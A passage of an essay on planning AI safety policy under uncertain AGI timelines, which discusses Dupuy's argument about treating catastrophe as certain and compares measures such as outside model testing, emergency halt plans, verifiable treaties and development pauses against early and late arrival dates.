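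Dupuy and Grinbaum add in *Living with uncertainty* (2005) that forecasts and actions influence each other. At the time, climate models projected warming of 1.5 to 6 °C by 2100, and about half of that range came from not knowing what governments would do. So when governments delay because the range is wide, part of the uncertainty they are waiting to resolve is about their own decisions.

Dupuy's remedy is to treat the future catastrophe as fixed and look back from it at the present, so that the prospect moves people to act. The forecast seems self-defeating, because people who prevent the catastrophe prove their own forecast wrong. Dupuy answers that the catastrophe stays in the future as an accident with a very small probability, ε. Deterrence works with probability 1 − ε, but only because ε is not zero. He considers ε a real indeterminacy in the future, not a measure of our ignorance.

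The first objection is that people often act against dangers they consider uncertain. They buy fire insurance without assuming a fire is certain, and President Ford ordered a national vaccination campaign because of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Dupuy's argument is stronger for dangers that nobody has experienced, and the COVID-19 record gives it some support.

His solution also assumes the strong response he says is missing. Suppose a catastrophe has a 40% chance if nobody does anything. For a published forecast of 1% to be accurate, publishing it must lead people to eliminate 97.5% of the risk. The forecast is wrong if people won't do that much about a 1% chance, and if they will, they don't need to treat the catastrophe as fixed.

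Certainty can also lead to resignation. In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "death with dignity" for his institute, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, and wrote that humanity would obviously not solve the problem of controlling AI "or even try very hard". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) begins with that post. Yet Yudkowsky later co-wrote a book urging governments to act, so his pessimism did not stop him from trying. How such certainty affects the public is an open question. A government that presents a possible catastrophe as certain also risks its credibility if nothing happens. It can reduce that risk by publishing a probability instead.

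### Planning for both early and late AI

Planners have to choose measures for advanced AI without knowing whether the early or the late forecasts are right. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher recommends a portfolio of work that makes sense whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040. He also supports a moratorium on superintelligence, a verifiable agreement between the United States and China, and moral norms against the most reckless research. The table applies the lead-time test to some possible measures.

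| Measure | If AGI arrives in 2027 | If AGI arrives around 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of models and reporting of incidents | Useful at once | Useful, and the records build up |
| Protecting models from theft | Useful at once | Useful, but needs constant upkeep |
| Emergency plans that settle who can halt a system | Essential | Useful only if governments keep them current |
| Training new safety researchers, which takes about five years | Too late | Among the best investments |
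| A treaty that inspectors can verify | Time only for a rough agreement | Time to develop inspection methods and build trust |
| A general halt to development | Has to start almost immediately | An early halt may cost decades of benefits or collapse before it is needed |

The first two measures are worthwhile in either case, so planners can adopt them without settling the dispute about dates. They can also make emergency plans, which are cheap enough to be worth having even if they go unused for decades.

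Probabilities matter when a measure helps only if AGI comes early or only if it comes late. If there is a 30% chance of AGI within five years, a five-year training programme has a 70% chance of finishing in time, so the risk of early AGI reduces its expected value by only 30%. A measure that helps only if AGI comes within five years has to do 2.3 times as much good in that case (0.7/0.3) to be equally worthwhile. It may well do so, because others will have had little time to prepare.

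A halt to development depends most on the date, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the hardest measure to justify. Governments could prepare for one now by developing ways to verify it, and put off the decision to impose it, much as the United States could have stored its vaccine in 1976. They would have to agree in advance on what would trigger the halt, such as an AI system carrying out a research project without human help, and on how quickly they would respond. The trigger would also have to come early enough to leave time to organise the halt. If that takes a year, a trigger that comes six months before AI is too powerful to stop would be too late.
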